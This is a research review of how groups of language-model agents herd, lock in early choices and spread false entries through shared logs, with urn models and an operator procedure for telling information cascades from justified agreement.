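| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
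| Average of eight other models | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

The ranking by the first 30 agents predicted the later agents' ranking better than the songs' independent appeal did for all 13 models under strong influence, and for every model except GPT-5 under weak influence. With Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, the later agents reproduced the ranking of the first 30 almost exactly, and the songs' independent appeal hardly mattered. People behaved this way only when the list was sorted by popularity.

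### More capable models diverged less

Models trained to reason before answering were less susceptible. Under strong influence, the other models diverged 3.2 times as far from their baselines and were nearly twice as unpredictable. Models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several capability tests, also tended to diverge less. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where it narrowly missed statistical significance.

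With 13 models, it is hard to separate reasoning from general capability, because the reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others 11. Reasoning alone may not be enough. Under strong influence, every reasoning model except GPT-5 nano, which scored only 19, diverged less than all the non-reasoning models.

De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models followed the majority more closely, which appears to be the opposite result. The tasks may explain the difference. When nothing distinguishes two options, the majority's choice is the only information an agent has, but an agent that has read a song's lyrics can use those too. More capable models may make better use of whatever information they have.

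Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility on simple tasks like this one to decline as models improve, but it persisted in Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model they tested. In both influence conditions, the choices of the first 30 Sonnet agents predicted later popularity better than choices in the independent world did.

### People corrected early errors more reliably

Human groups moved back towards their independent ranking in 15 of the 16 influence worlds. The average correlation with that ranking rose from 0.633 in the earlier half to 0.773 in the later half under weak influence, and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Model groups moved towards the independent ranking in some worlds and away from it in others, and their average change under strong influence was close to zero.

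The test is most informative for models that diverged widely from their independent choices, because a change near zero can mean either that a model did not correct its drift or that it had little to correct. Gemma 3 4B had drifted far from its independent choices, while GPT-5 had stayed close to its own throughout. The sequences also ended after 720 agents, and Hashemi and colleagues point out that correction might still occur in longer ones.

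Changing the settings altered the size of the effects but did not remove them. Lowering the temperature of the eight non-reasoning models from 1.0 to 0.7, which makes their output less random, slightly increased their average divergence from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the average divergence across all 13 models from 1.19 to 0.75. Part of the lock-in therefore came from what agents chose to look at, since they can't discover that a song is good without opening it. Agents could miss a fault in the cache for the same reason if they never inspect it.

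### What the songs leave open

The comparison with people is rough. The human participants heard music by real bands, chose how many songs to sample, and downloaded the ones they liked. The agents read lyrics, always picked four songs, and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues say that ruling out these differences as the explanation would require an experiment with people on the same task.

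The task also measures taste, so an agent that recommends a popular song hasn't made a mistake, even if its choice departs from the independent baseline. The agents had no incentive to be accurate. Each population consisted of a single model, so the results don't show whether a mixed group would be harder or easier to sway. The agents saw only counts, whereas log entries usually contain words.

### Groups that judged true and false claims

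In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) tested groups on questions with a right answer. Groups of 32 agents, all built on Llama 3.1 8B, judged claims about climate change. Fukushima set the agents' starting opinions so that a chosen share of the group was right. In each of eight rounds, the agents wrote short messages supporting their current answers, read messages from a few others, and answered again.

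Before testing any groups, Fukushima queried single agents 31,824 times, varying how many messages they read and how many of those supported each answer. An agent's answer depended on the sum of three things: its initial leaning, the influence of each message supporting the right answer, and the influence of each message supporting the wrong one. Each message had less influence when the agent read more of them. Fukushima used these measurements to predict that no group would settle on the wrong answer, whatever its starting point, if agents read on average fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages.

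The prediction failed. Across 1,414 runs, the right answer won less than half the time, whatever the starting point and however much the agents read. Even when 24 of the 32 agents started with the right answer, it won in only 28% to 45% of runs.

Fukushima traced the failure to the agents' initial lean. The prediction used the average lean for an earlier set of claims, on which an agent that had read no messages would be right about 72% of the time. On the four claims in the group runs, such an agent would be right only 54% to 63% of the time. When the prediction used the leans for those four claims and kept the same message weights, it matched what the groups had done.

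On their own, agents would have leaned slightly towards the right answer, but reading each other's messages led them to the wrong one. When an agent read 12 messages, each message for the wrong answer moved its log-odds by 0.39 towards that answer, compared with only 0.23 for each message supporting the right answer. At those rates, six messages on each side would lower the chance of a right answer from 54–63% to 31–40%.

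The imbalance came from how the claims were worded. All four claims were false, so agents that gave the wrong answer were affirming them. Fukushima reworded the claims so that affirming them was the right answer, and the groups again moved toward affirming. On average, 98% to 100% of the agents ended up right, compared with 0% to 43% under the original wording. An operator could check for the same bias by asking one group whether the cache is faulty and another whether it is working properly.

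These Llama groups didn't lock in early choices. For three of the four claims, the corrected theory predicts that the wrong answer will win from any starting point, so the groups ended up with the wrong answer as readily from a right majority as from a wrong one. If every group had started with a wrong majority, the endings would have been the same, and an experimenter could have mistaken them for lock-in.

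The outcome in groups built on another model, Qwen3 8B, did depend on the agents' initial opinions. For one claim, single-agent measurements predicted a tipping point at 70% to 71% of agents starting out right, and the observed tipping points were between 69% and 75%. Groups that started well below them usually ended up wrong, while groups that started well above them ended up right. In another test with eight claims, the measurements correctly predicted whether a tipping point existed in 15 of 16 conditions, and the predicted and observed positions differed by an average of four percentage points.

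### Near-total agreement among large models

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* reports the highest agreement. Four agents with different roles (regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate) took turns judging each of 5,760 invented credit applications. Each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1% of errors.

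Agreement alone doesn't show that any agent ignored its own evidence, because all four ran on the same model and read the same application. We would also need to know how often they agree when they work separately. The study tested this in another arrangement, but for that arrangement it reports only the decisions of a fifth agent that acted as judge.

With Llama 3.1 70B, the approval rate ranged from 71.5% to 93.2%, depending on the order in which the four roles spoke. The group must therefore have refused at least 21.7% of the applications in one order and approved them in another. Because the agents nearly always agreed within each order, all four must have changed their answers on almost all of those applications. Shared judgement can't explain these changes, since the applications and roles were the same. The group approved the fewest applications when the risk manager spoke first.

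This supports the study's claim that early opinions influence later agents, at least for about a fifth of the applications. For the rest, the agents may have agreed because each would have reached the same decision on its own.

### Predicting a group from one agent

Running hundreds of agents many times takes a lot of compute, so it would help if measurements on one agent could predict what a group will do. Baumann and Starnini tested whether they can, using four political posts and networks of 1,000 of their post-sharing agents, built on the model Mistral 7B.

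The researchers first measured how a single agent responds. They queried it 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of those accounts that had shared the post. The proportion of accounts that had shared the post didn't by itself determine the response. An agent that saw 2 of 10 accounts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while one that saw 20 of 100 did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. The post's wording mattered most when agents followed few accounts. When one of three accounts had shared the post, agents shared a statement supporting gun ownership 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

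Agents that declined to share a post could decide again whenever another account they followed shared it. An agent with a 10% chance of sharing at each decision has a 41% chance of sharing by the fifth. A log could have a similar effect if agents reread it throughout a long task, because each reading gives them another chance to adopt its claims.

The measured responses predicted how far posts spread in the full networks, including how many initial sharers were needed to reach most agents. The predictions were wrong when Baumann and Starnini replaced these responses with an average that ignored how many accounts each agent followed. For three of the four posts, the average overestimated how easily the post spread in every network. For the gun-ownership post in a sparse network, it failed to predict that sharing would grow from fewer than 2% of agents to 73%.

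Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that good predictions were to be expected here, because each agent decided without memory and responded only to facts that the researchers had recorded. Agents that read free text may respond to details that nobody measured. Fukushima's first prediction failed in a similar way, because the agents' lean on one set of claims didn't carry over to another. An operator who wants to predict a group's behavior from one agent should therefore test that agent with the same question, wording, and log length that it will see in use.

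### Which of these results are cascades

To observe an information cascade, an experimenter must know what private evidence each agent had and what it would have chosen with different evidence. None of these five group experiments gave agents private signals of known precision.

| Study | What agents could go on besides others' choices | Is there a right answer? | What the groups showed |
|---|---|---|---|
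| De Marzo and colleagues | Nothing | No | A herd that settles on an arbitrary convention |
| Hashemi and colleagues | A persona and the lyrics of four songs | No | Herds that depend on early choices |
| Fukushima | The model's own opinion of the claim | Yes | Herds on the wrong answer, dependent on the starting opinions only in some cases |
| *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* | The same application for every agent | Yes, under a fixed scoring rule | Agreement that depends partly on who speaks first |
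| Baumann and Starnini | The text of the post | No | The spread of a behaviour through a network |

All five studies therefore show herds or the spread of a behaviour, but none establishes a cascade in the strict sense. In three of them, the measured or fitted responses suggest that agents could still choose either option. The curves fitted by Fukushima and by De Marzo and colleagues always leave some chance of dissent, and Baumann and Starnini's agents often declined to share a post that others had shared.

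The song experiment comes closest to the version of the theory in which people stop checking options because checking takes effort or money. Agents read only four songs, and popularity influenced which ones they opened. A song that nobody opened therefore stayed unknown however good it was, which is the outcome economists describe.

Earlier experiments met more of the strict definition of a cascade. Jain and Krishnamurthy's agents entered cascades, but those agents relied on a Bayesian engine. Hansen and Lee's method detects cascades directly in ordinary language models, but they used it in a market, where following the crowd is often unprofitable. An experiment that used this method in repeated runs from an empty log could show whether language models enter cascades when they are only trying to find the right answer.

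One public test result can break a cascade among rational readers, but a herd that forms because agents generally tend to follow the majority may be harder to break. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that in later work, groups of individually well-behaved agents settled into bad collective states through conformity alone, and that reversing the conditions that caused the shift did not simply undo it.

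## Predicting errors in a record that agents both read and write

An agent working with a long log usually retrieves a few entries, answers, and adds its answer for others to retrieve. In *INMS* (2024), for example, agents write question-and-answer pairs to a shared pool and search it when they face a new question. The cascade formula doesn't fit this arrangement, because it assumes that every agent sees all the earlier entries and has its own test result. The simplest model that fits leaves out the tests and has each agent repeat whatever it retrieves.

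### Pólya's urn

Pólya's urn contains balls of two colours. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another ball of the same colour. An agent does the same with a log when it retrieves one random entry and repeats it, so its chance of asserting a falsehood equals the falsehood's share of the log.

The share of false entries stays the same on average. If 30% of the entries are false, the next entry has a 30% chance of being false, and so does the hundredth entry from now, averaged over all the entries that might come in between. But each individual log drifts away from its starting share and settles at a level that depends mostly on the early draws. *A Polya Urn Document Language Model for Improved Information Retrieval* (2015) uses the urn to model how words repeat within a document, and explains that the proportions converge to a Dirichlet distribution whose shape depends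 on the starting counts.

Suppose a log starts with one true entry and one false one. The next two entries are both false with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, both true with probability 1/3, and one of each with probability 1/3. More generally, a particular sequence of *N* new entries, of which *j* are false, has probability *j*!(*N* − *j*)!/(*N* + 1)!. There are *N*!/(*j*!(*N* − *j*)!) such sequences, so every possible number of false entries has probability 1/(*N* + 1). The log is as likely to end up 3% false as 50% or 97% false.

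A log that starts with nine true entries and one false one is much safer. The final false share *x* then has density 9(1 − *x*)⁸, so it exceeds one half with probability (1/2)⁹, or about 0.2%. The average final false share is still 10%, but nearly all logs keep their true majority. By symmetry, if nine of the first ten entries are false, true entries have about a 0.2% chance of becoming the settled majority.

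### The copy function

The copy function gives the probability that an agent asserts a falsehood, given the share of retrieved entries that assert it. In Pólya's urn, this probability equals the share, so the function's graph is a straight diagonal line. But agents need not repeat entries in proportion to how often they see them. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) covers a more general urn, in which the graph can be a curve.

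Suppose that each agent retrieves three random entries and repeats the majority. If a share *f* of a large log is false, then

P(next entry is false) = *f*³ + 3*f*²(1 − *f*) = 3*f*² − 2*f*³

This curve is S-shaped. When less than half of the log is false, the curve runs below the diagonal, which means new entries are false less often than old ones, so the false share falls. When more than half is false, the curve runs above the diagonal and the false share rises.

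| False share now | Next entry false, if agents repeat one random entry | Next entry false, if agents follow a majority of three | Share after the log grows sixteenfold, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50%, until chance tips it either way |
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 93.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

The last column assumes a log so large that chance hardly matters. In a small log, a few answers that happen to be false can move the false share past the middle, after which it keeps rising on average. Adding one entry to a log of *n* entries changes the share by an average of (P(next entry is false) − *f*)/(*n* + 1), so doubling the log from 10 entries to 20 moves the share about as far as doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000.

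The steepness of the curve at the midpoint determines whether a balanced log splits like this. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) describes the same boundary for an urn with adjustable reinforcement. One colour takes over if the reinforcement is stronger than proportional, and the colours even out if it is weaker, with Pólya's urn at the boundary. De Marzo and colleagues' majority force has the same boundary at β = 1, where their curve is exactly as steep as the diagonal when the group is evenly split.

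### Ten entries that grew to 160

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured copy functions and observed what happened to the logs. The paper is a preprint, and its code and data will stay private until it is accepted for publication.

Each log started with ten entries about one invented fact, such as a revenue of 68.91 million for a company called Baldrix Holdings. The false entries differed from the true ones by one digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent retrieved eight entries at random, answered a plain question about the fact, and added its answer to the log. The prompt contained no warning about errors. The experiment used five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, first with three random seeds each and then with 44 new ones. Each seed corresponded to a different invented fact.

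In the larger set of 220 runs, nine of the ten starting entries were false. In 173 runs, the log ended with a false majority, which Chen and colleagues call capture. Those logs ended 95% false on average. Another 39 runs ended with at most 31% false entries, and the other eight finished in between. The average across all runs was 79% false, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of that average.

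An operator who measured only the average could therefore expect a moderately contaminated log, which almost never occurs. Proportional copying, as in Pólya's urn, would have kept a false majority in 99.8% of runs from the same start, so these models cleaned their logs far more often than that process would have.

The experiment had a single model writing to its own log, but the calculation extends to a group. If agents with different copy functions take turns at random, the calculation uses the average of those functions. An experimenter would have to measure the functions on entries that other agents wrote, since models can give more weight to a message labelled as their own.

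### Simulating a log from its copy function

To test whether the copy function was enough to explain the results, Chen and colleagues replaced each model with a program that wrote false entries at the measured rates. The table gives the rates for some of the possible samples of eight, and the share of runs that ended in capture.

| Reader | False answer, 2 of 8 entries false | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | Capture, observed | Capture, simulated |
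|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional copying | 25% | 50% | 75% | 88% | – | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5% | 3% | 10% | 93% | 68.2% | 61.4% |
| Phi-4 | 6% | 21% | 52% | 91% | 72.7% | 80.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 13% | 27% | 59% | 86% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 4% | 21% | 71% | 86% | 81.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

When all eight entries were false, every model repeated the false claim every time. The simulations correctly predicted how the models ranked by capture rate, allowing for ties, and the predicted rates were within nine percentage points of the observed rates.

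That accuracy depended on measuring enough facts. Curves from the first three facts predicted capture in 9% of Gemma's runs, but it happened in 68%. The predictions were too low for every model except Qwen, which was already at 100%. In a stricter test, the researchers measured the curves on half of the 44 facts and predicted the runs on the other half, with an average error of 7 to 8 percentage points.

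The curves also show that Gemma gave the false answer 5% of the time when two of the eight entries were false, but the true answer 90% of the time when two of the eight were true. This difference is odd because an agent that knows nothing about a fact can't tell which value is true, so the two rates should be the same.

Runs with other starting mixes are even harder to explain. When only one of Gemma's ten starting entries was false, 10 of 20 runs ended in capture, compared with 0.2% of runs in Pólya's urn. Gemma's curve in the table can't explain this, because it lies below the diagonal almost everywhere and so predicts even fewer captures than the urn does. Capture was most frequent, at 15 of 20 runs, when half of the starting entries were false.

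One possible explanation is that a model is biased toward one of the two numbers for reasons unrelated to which is true. When the bias favors the true number, the share of false entries in the log falls even if it starts high. The share passes through the middle range as it falls, so the middle of the measured curve would come mostly from facts of this kind. When the bias favors the false number, a single false entry may be enough for false entries to take over the log.

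Chen and colleagues do not settle the mechanism, but some of their results fit this explanation. In the 220 runs, the choice of seed, and therefore of fact, accounted for 58% of the variation in final shares, and the choice of model for only 6%. In another set of runs, in which they added true entries early, all five models ended with mostly false logs on four facts and mostly clean ones on the other five.

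The two peaks may therefore reflect differences between facts as well as luck in the early draws. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to repeat runs on the same invented fact with different random samples. Differences between facts would also explain why the curves from the first three runs predicted the later ones so badly, much as Fukushima's first prediction failed on new claims.

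### How early the outcome is settled

In the first 15 runs, Chen and colleagues checked at step 2 whether the false share had risen or fallen from its starting level. In 12 of them, the direction of change correctly predicted whether the log would end in capture. Waiting until step 30 did not improve the prediction.

Gemma's cleanest and most contaminated runs diverged at the first answer. Both agents retrieved seven false entries and one true one. The agent in the cleanest run wrote the true answer, and its log ended 6.9% false, while the other agent wrote the false answer and never gave a true one in 150 steps.

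Gemma's measured curve helps show how one answer could matter so much. When nine of ten entries are false, a sample of eight always contains at least seven false ones, and the chance of a false answer is about 94%. If the agent writes a false answer, the chance for the next answer is about 95%. If it writes the truth, the next sample may contain two true entries, and the chance of a false answer drops to 51%. A lone true entry also appears in fewer samples as the log grows, from 80% of samples with ten entries to only 8% with a hundred.

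This calculation uses an average curve, so it can't distinguish an unlucky first answer from a fact on which the model favoured the false number from the start. Either would appear as an early move toward the final result. Chen and colleagues could not derive the timing from their equations. The limit on how much each new entry can change the share still lets a log reach either extreme until step 49.

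### Copying without a private signal

Lock-in on the invented facts is not an information cascade, because the agents had no private signal to ignore. The models never answered questions about such facts correctly when the log was empty, and the agents ran no tests. An agent that retrieves seven entries for one number and one entry for another has a good reason to repeat the more common number, unless it knows that the seven entries came from copying.

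The same point affects how to interpret the results for larger models. Chen and colleagues started Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o with nine false entries and expected capture in fewer than half of the runs. Capture occurred in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 14 of 20 with GPT-4o, or 85% overall. (The paper's detailed results and abstract both give 85%, but its overview figure gives 78.6%, which matches the 173 of 220 runs with the smaller models.) A simulation using each model's own copy function predicted the exact rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but gave 90% for GPT-4o, which was 20 percentage points too high.

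Both models are more than a year old as of October 2026, but a newer model would be no better at working out an invented revenue figure. The high capture rate is therefore weak evidence about tasks where a capable model can check or recall the answer.

### When the model knows something about the fact

Chen and colleagues ran the same loop on 36 real facts from Wikidata, each pairing a place with its capital. The false entries named another real capital. To measure what the models already knew, they first asked each question ten times with an empty log. The models' success rates ranged from 0 to 100%.

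Prior knowledge made the agents less likely to copy. When every retrieved entry was false, they repeated a falsehood 71.1% of the time in the third of cases with the least prior knowledge and 41.1% of the time in the third with the most. On invented facts, they did so 100% of the time. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the difference between real and invented facts, because even on real facts that the agents never got right from an empty log, they copied a unanimously false sample only 70% of the time.

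Capture was also much less common on real facts than on invented ones. When Granite and Ministral ran the loop on real facts, starting with nine false entries out of ten, 61 of 360 runs (17%) ended in capture. On invented facts, 67 of the same two models' 88 runs (76%) had ended in capture. When the models started with one false entry out of ten, 19 of 360 runs on real facts (5%) ended in capture.

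In cascade theory, what a model already knows acts as a private signal. This signal still influenced the agents' answers when the whole sample contradicted it, so the agents were not in an information cascade. But agents built on the same model share this signal, and if the model has a fact wrong, the signal would push all of them away from the correct answer.

Whether a rare error spreads depends on how often agents repeat it when only one of the entries they retrieve is false. If a small share *f* of a log is false, an agent that retrieves eight entries sees a false one with a probability of about 8*f*. If it repeats the falsehood with probability *c* when the other seven entries are correct, the next entry is false with a probability of about 8*fc*. The error tends to spread if this exceeds *f*, which requires *c* to be greater than 1/8, or 12.5%. For agents that retrieve 20 entries, the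 threshold is only 5% because they see the error more often.

Chen and colleagues tested this threshold on the 360 real-fact runs that started with one false entry. They used how often the agent had repeated a lone false entry to predict whether the false share would end above or below its starting 10%. They were right in 353 runs, or 98%.

The result supports the threshold, but it is not quite a forecast, because each copying rate came from the same run whose outcome it predicted. Errors also fell in most of these logs, so always predicting a fall could have been right in as many as 341 runs. An operator would want to measure the copying rate on separate questions first, then check how well it predicts the outcomes of new runs.

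### What the search returns

In the main experiments, the eight entries were a random sample. Many real systems instead use embedding retrieval, which turns texts into lists of numbers and returns the entries whose lists are most similar to the question's. Chen and colleagues tried this on invented facts, in a log that also held 90 unrelated entries. Compared with random sampling, embedding retrieval reduced capture from 53% to 3% of runs when one of the ten relevant starting entries was false, but raised it from 93% to 100% when nine were false.

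The search made such a difference because it kept returning the same entries. In one check, it returned the same eight entries on 59 out of 59 consecutive steps, while random sampling never did. A question about a company's revenue doesn't contain the answer, so an entry's similarity to the question is almost no help in telling which number is right. The agent kept seeing much the same evidence and giving the same answer, and the log moved towards whichever value had the early majority.

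Fixing only some of the places in the sample had an intermediate effect. In another set of runs that started with one false entry, capture happened in 45% of runs when all eight places were random, 35% when the search fixed two of them, 15% when it fixed four, 20% when it fixed six, and none when it fixed all eight.

An agent that retrieves only one entry behaves like Pólya's urn. No run ended in capture when it started with one false entry out of ten, and every run did when it started with nine. These results are close to the capture rates the urn model predicts, 0.2% and 99.8%.

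Other search methods may favour the earliest entries even more. The researchers checked two methods that match words or short strings of characters, without running the full loop. Both gave all the relevant entries the same score and broke the tie by order of insertion, so the search always returned the eight oldest. A reader of such a log would never see later corrections. Entries in a debugging log vary more in their wording than these did, so an operator would need to check which entries the search returns and whether they change as the log grows.

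### Logs that overwrite entries

These results all come from append-only logs, which keep every entry, so copying can lower the share of true entries but can't remove them. In the runs that started with one true entry, that entry was still there at the end, so at most 159 of the 160 entries (99.4%) could be false.

Models can still find the correct answer in a log that is mostly false. Chen and colleagues built logs that were 90% false and had models answer each question eight times, with a new random sample each time. Phi-4 was right in 23% of single attempts, but it answered 75% of the questions correctly at least once in eight attempts. An operator who saw only one answer per question would underestimate how much correct information the log still contained.

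Other systems overwrite old entries, which can make an error more likely to take over. Suppose a log is full, with nine true entries and one false one. Each agent repeats a random entry, and its answer replaces another entry chosen at random. As in Pólya's urn, the false share stays at 10% on average. But a log of fixed size eventually becomes unanimous, and agents that only copy can't bring back an answer that has disappeared. For the average to stay at 10%, the log must become entirely false 10% of the time. In an append-only log, the same agents would produce a false majority only 0.2% of the time.

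Overwriting works better when agents have evidence of their own. Suppose the log stores only the current diagnosis, and each agent corrects a wrong diagnosis with probability 20% and replaces a right one with a wrong one with probability 5%. In the long run, the diagnosis is wrong 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20) = 20% of the time, whether the first diagnosis was right or wrong.

If the same agents each read one random entry from an append-only log and added their answer, the share of false entries would also approach 20%, but slowly. A log that began with nine false entries out of ten would still be about 55% false after 150 more were added, because every old error remains available to readers. Chen and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2026), who characterised a steady state of this kind in agent memories that update or replace their contents.

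Operators can draw on less research about revising a log than about filling one. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, found that studies focus more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing it, recovering from errors or discarding information.

Some systems fall between the two designs because agents read only recent entries. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), pairs of agents repeatedly choose between two words, and each agent remembers a limited number of its latest interactions. The paper represents each model by its probability of choosing a word given each possible state of that memory, which is a more detailed version of a copy function.

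The same limit can apply to a log that keeps every entry. If agents read only the latest 20 entries, 20 false answers in a row are enough to hide every true entry from the next reader. The true entries remain in the log, but agents that rely only on what they read will never repeat them.

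## Telling a cascade from justified agreement

Suppose 19 of the 20 agents in a running system have written "database". The log could look the same whether they copied the first few entries or their own tests pointed to the database. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, calls this the reflection problem and compares it to watching a person and a mirror image move together. Someone who sees only the movements can't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

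In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say that an investor herds if she would have bought without knowing what others did, but decides against it when she learns that they stayed out. If investors act alike only because they face similar problems with similar information, Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and warn that market data may never be enough to distinguish the two. An operator can test for herding in a software agent by rerunning it with the other agents' log entries hidden, which is impossible with a human trader, provided the system has saved what the agent had in its context.

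The procedure has four steps. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | What the operator does | Result in the invented example | Result to expect if the agents' own evidence explained the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hides the log and replays all 20 decisions | 11 agents write "database", 9 write "cache" | About 19 still write "database" |
| 2 | Keeps the log and reverses each agent's test result | 16 agents make the same choice either way | Most choices change with the test |
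| 3 | Lets agents whose tests pointed to the cache go first | 18 agents write "cache" | Most still write "database" |
| 4 | Restarts ten groups from an empty log | Six groups settle on the database, four on the cache | Nearly all groups settle on the database |

### Hiding the log

To get the independent baseline, the operator restores each agent's context from just before it wrote its entry, removes the log and any notes in which the agent quoted it, and lets the agent decide again. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes such replays, which delete chosen messages from a shared board and reset the affected parts of the agent's private state to their starting text. Deleting randomly chosen messages serves as a control, since any change to a prompt might alter the answer.

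Replaying only the final decision can leave some of the log's influence in place. If Agent 7 tested the database because earlier entries blamed it, the test results stay in the agent's context after the log is removed. The operator then has to restart the agent from a point before it first read the log and let it choose its tests again. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, popularity similarly influenced which lyrics agents read.

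Some answers will change between replays even when the prompt stays the same. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents playing a social-deduction game, used a model that can do this even at temperature 0. The researchers therefore replayed each saved decision point twice unchanged and compared the altered replays with these controls. An operator should also run control replays with the log left in place. If those gave anywhere from 12 to 19 votes for "database", a drop to 11 without the log would mean little.

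If the unaltered replays in the example give 18 or 19 votes for "database", hiding the log changes the answers of about eight agents. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* counts a deletion as effective only if it at least halves the rate of the response and the 95% intervals for the two rates do not overlap. A drop from 95% to 55% does not meet the halving requirement, which is too strict for a choice between two options because agents that guessed would still write "database" half the time.

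The baseline also recovers evidence that the log lost. Suppose that each agent relies on its own test when it can't see the log, and that the tests have a precision of 0.7 and err independently. Eleven results for the database and nine against it give odds of about 5.4 to one in its favor, the same as two matching entries would. A naive reader of the original log would put the odds at about four million to one. The database is still the better guess, and the agents may well be right, but their agreement greatly overstates the evidence.

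If 19 agents had still written "database" with the log hidden, the log would not explain their agreement, but an error that all the agents share could.

Replaying decisions in bulk is practical. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) replayed 240 stored decisions by Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, giving two other models the same histories. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the original choice 95.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini 94.2%, where chance would give 10%. Every replay included the history, so these figures can't show whether the models would have made the same choices without it.

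### Reversing an agent's evidence

A drop in the baseline shows that the log influenced the agents, but a log is meant to influence them. In a cascade, reversing an agent's private signal should not change its choice. To test for this, the operator leaves the log unchanged, edits the agent's test output to point to the other component, removes any reasoning that followed the original output, and lets the agent continue.

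In the example, 11 tests pointed to the database and nine to the cache. Eight of the nine agents whose tests pointed to the cache still wrote "database", so the original run already shows that they went against their evidence. Reversing their results would only make the evidence agree with the log. The informative replays are those of the 11 agents whose tests agreed with the log. When their results are reversed, Agents 1 and 2 and one later agent switch to "cache", but the other eight still write "database". Together with the earlier eight, that makes 16 agents whose choice didn't depend on their test. The one agent that originally wrote "cache" switches to "database" when its result is reversed, so its choice did depend on its test.

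The operator should also reverse the test results with the log hidden. If an agent's choice still doesn't change, the agent is ignoring its test for a reason other than the log.

An operator can also check by asking agents for probabilities. If Agent 3's test points away from the database instead of toward it, a rational Agent 3 still writes "database", but the probability it gives falls from 93% to 70%. If the probability stays at 93%, the agent may be conforming or may have overlooked its test. It may also ignore evidence that would persuade a rational reader. The operator can test for this by giving it a trace that rules out the database.

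Çelen and Kariv used a related method with people. Participants received private signals of varying strength and said how strong a signal they would need to choose one option over the other. A participant in a cascade sets a threshold that no possible signal can reach.

An operator can't reverse all of an agent's private evidence by editing the context, because some of it is knowledge that the model acquired in training. For a question that agents answer from memory, the replays can show that the log changed their answers, but not whether the opposite knowledge would have changed them back.

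An agent can also have a good reason to ignore its test. If Agent 1 pasted in a trace that proves the database is at fault, every later agent should write "database" whatever a 70% test shows. This meets the definition of a cascade, but the agreement is justified because it rests on proof. Hiding the log and reversing the tests would produce much the same results here as in a cascade that rests on two noisy tests.

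### Changing the order of the entries

Agreement based on good evidence should persist if the evidence arrives in a different order. Replacing the first entries is a rougher test, because it can remove evidence as well as change who goes first. If the first entry contains a proof, deleting it should change the outcome.

The simple binary model predicts how much order matters in the example. If the 11 results for the database and nine for the cache arrive in random order, the database gets two ahead first about 62% of the time, and the cache about 38%.

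To test whether the early entries mattered, the operator has to change them and replay every entry that came after. If the operator changes the first two entries to "cache" and replays only Agent 20, that agent still sees 16 entries for the database, most of them influenced by the original two. It will probably write "database", and the operator could wrongly conclude that the early entries didn't matter.

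*Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) measures a message's direct effect on the answer of the agent that receives it, holding the task and the preceding conversation fixed. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results at one step, reuses the recorded steps before it, and lets the agent continue from there, so the measured effect includes everything the agent then does differently. To measure the full effect of a log entry, the replay also has to continue through all the later agents.

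### Restarting whole groups

One reordered run that ends in "cache" could be a fluke, so the operator restarts several groups from the same point and compares their conclusions. In the example, ten groups each get the same 20 test results in a new random order. Six groups settle on the database and four on the cache. Since every group had the same evidence, the difference must come from the order or from random variation in the agents' answers.

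Restarting from a later point in the log can show when the outcome became fixed. Suppose the operator starts ten more groups with the first two "database" entries already in the log, and all ten settle on the database. This suggests that two entries were enough to decide the outcome. If the groups still reach different answers, the operator can try again from entry 5 or entry 10.

Each run should count as one observation, because agents that read the log can copy earlier entries. If agents chose independently by tossing coins, 19 or more out of 20 would pick the database only once in about 50,000 runs. But if everyone from Agent 3 onwards copies the first two entries, worthless tests would produce near-unanimity for the database about half the time. The ten groups that started from an empty log therefore provide only ten observations of how a group ends, even though they contain 200 entries.

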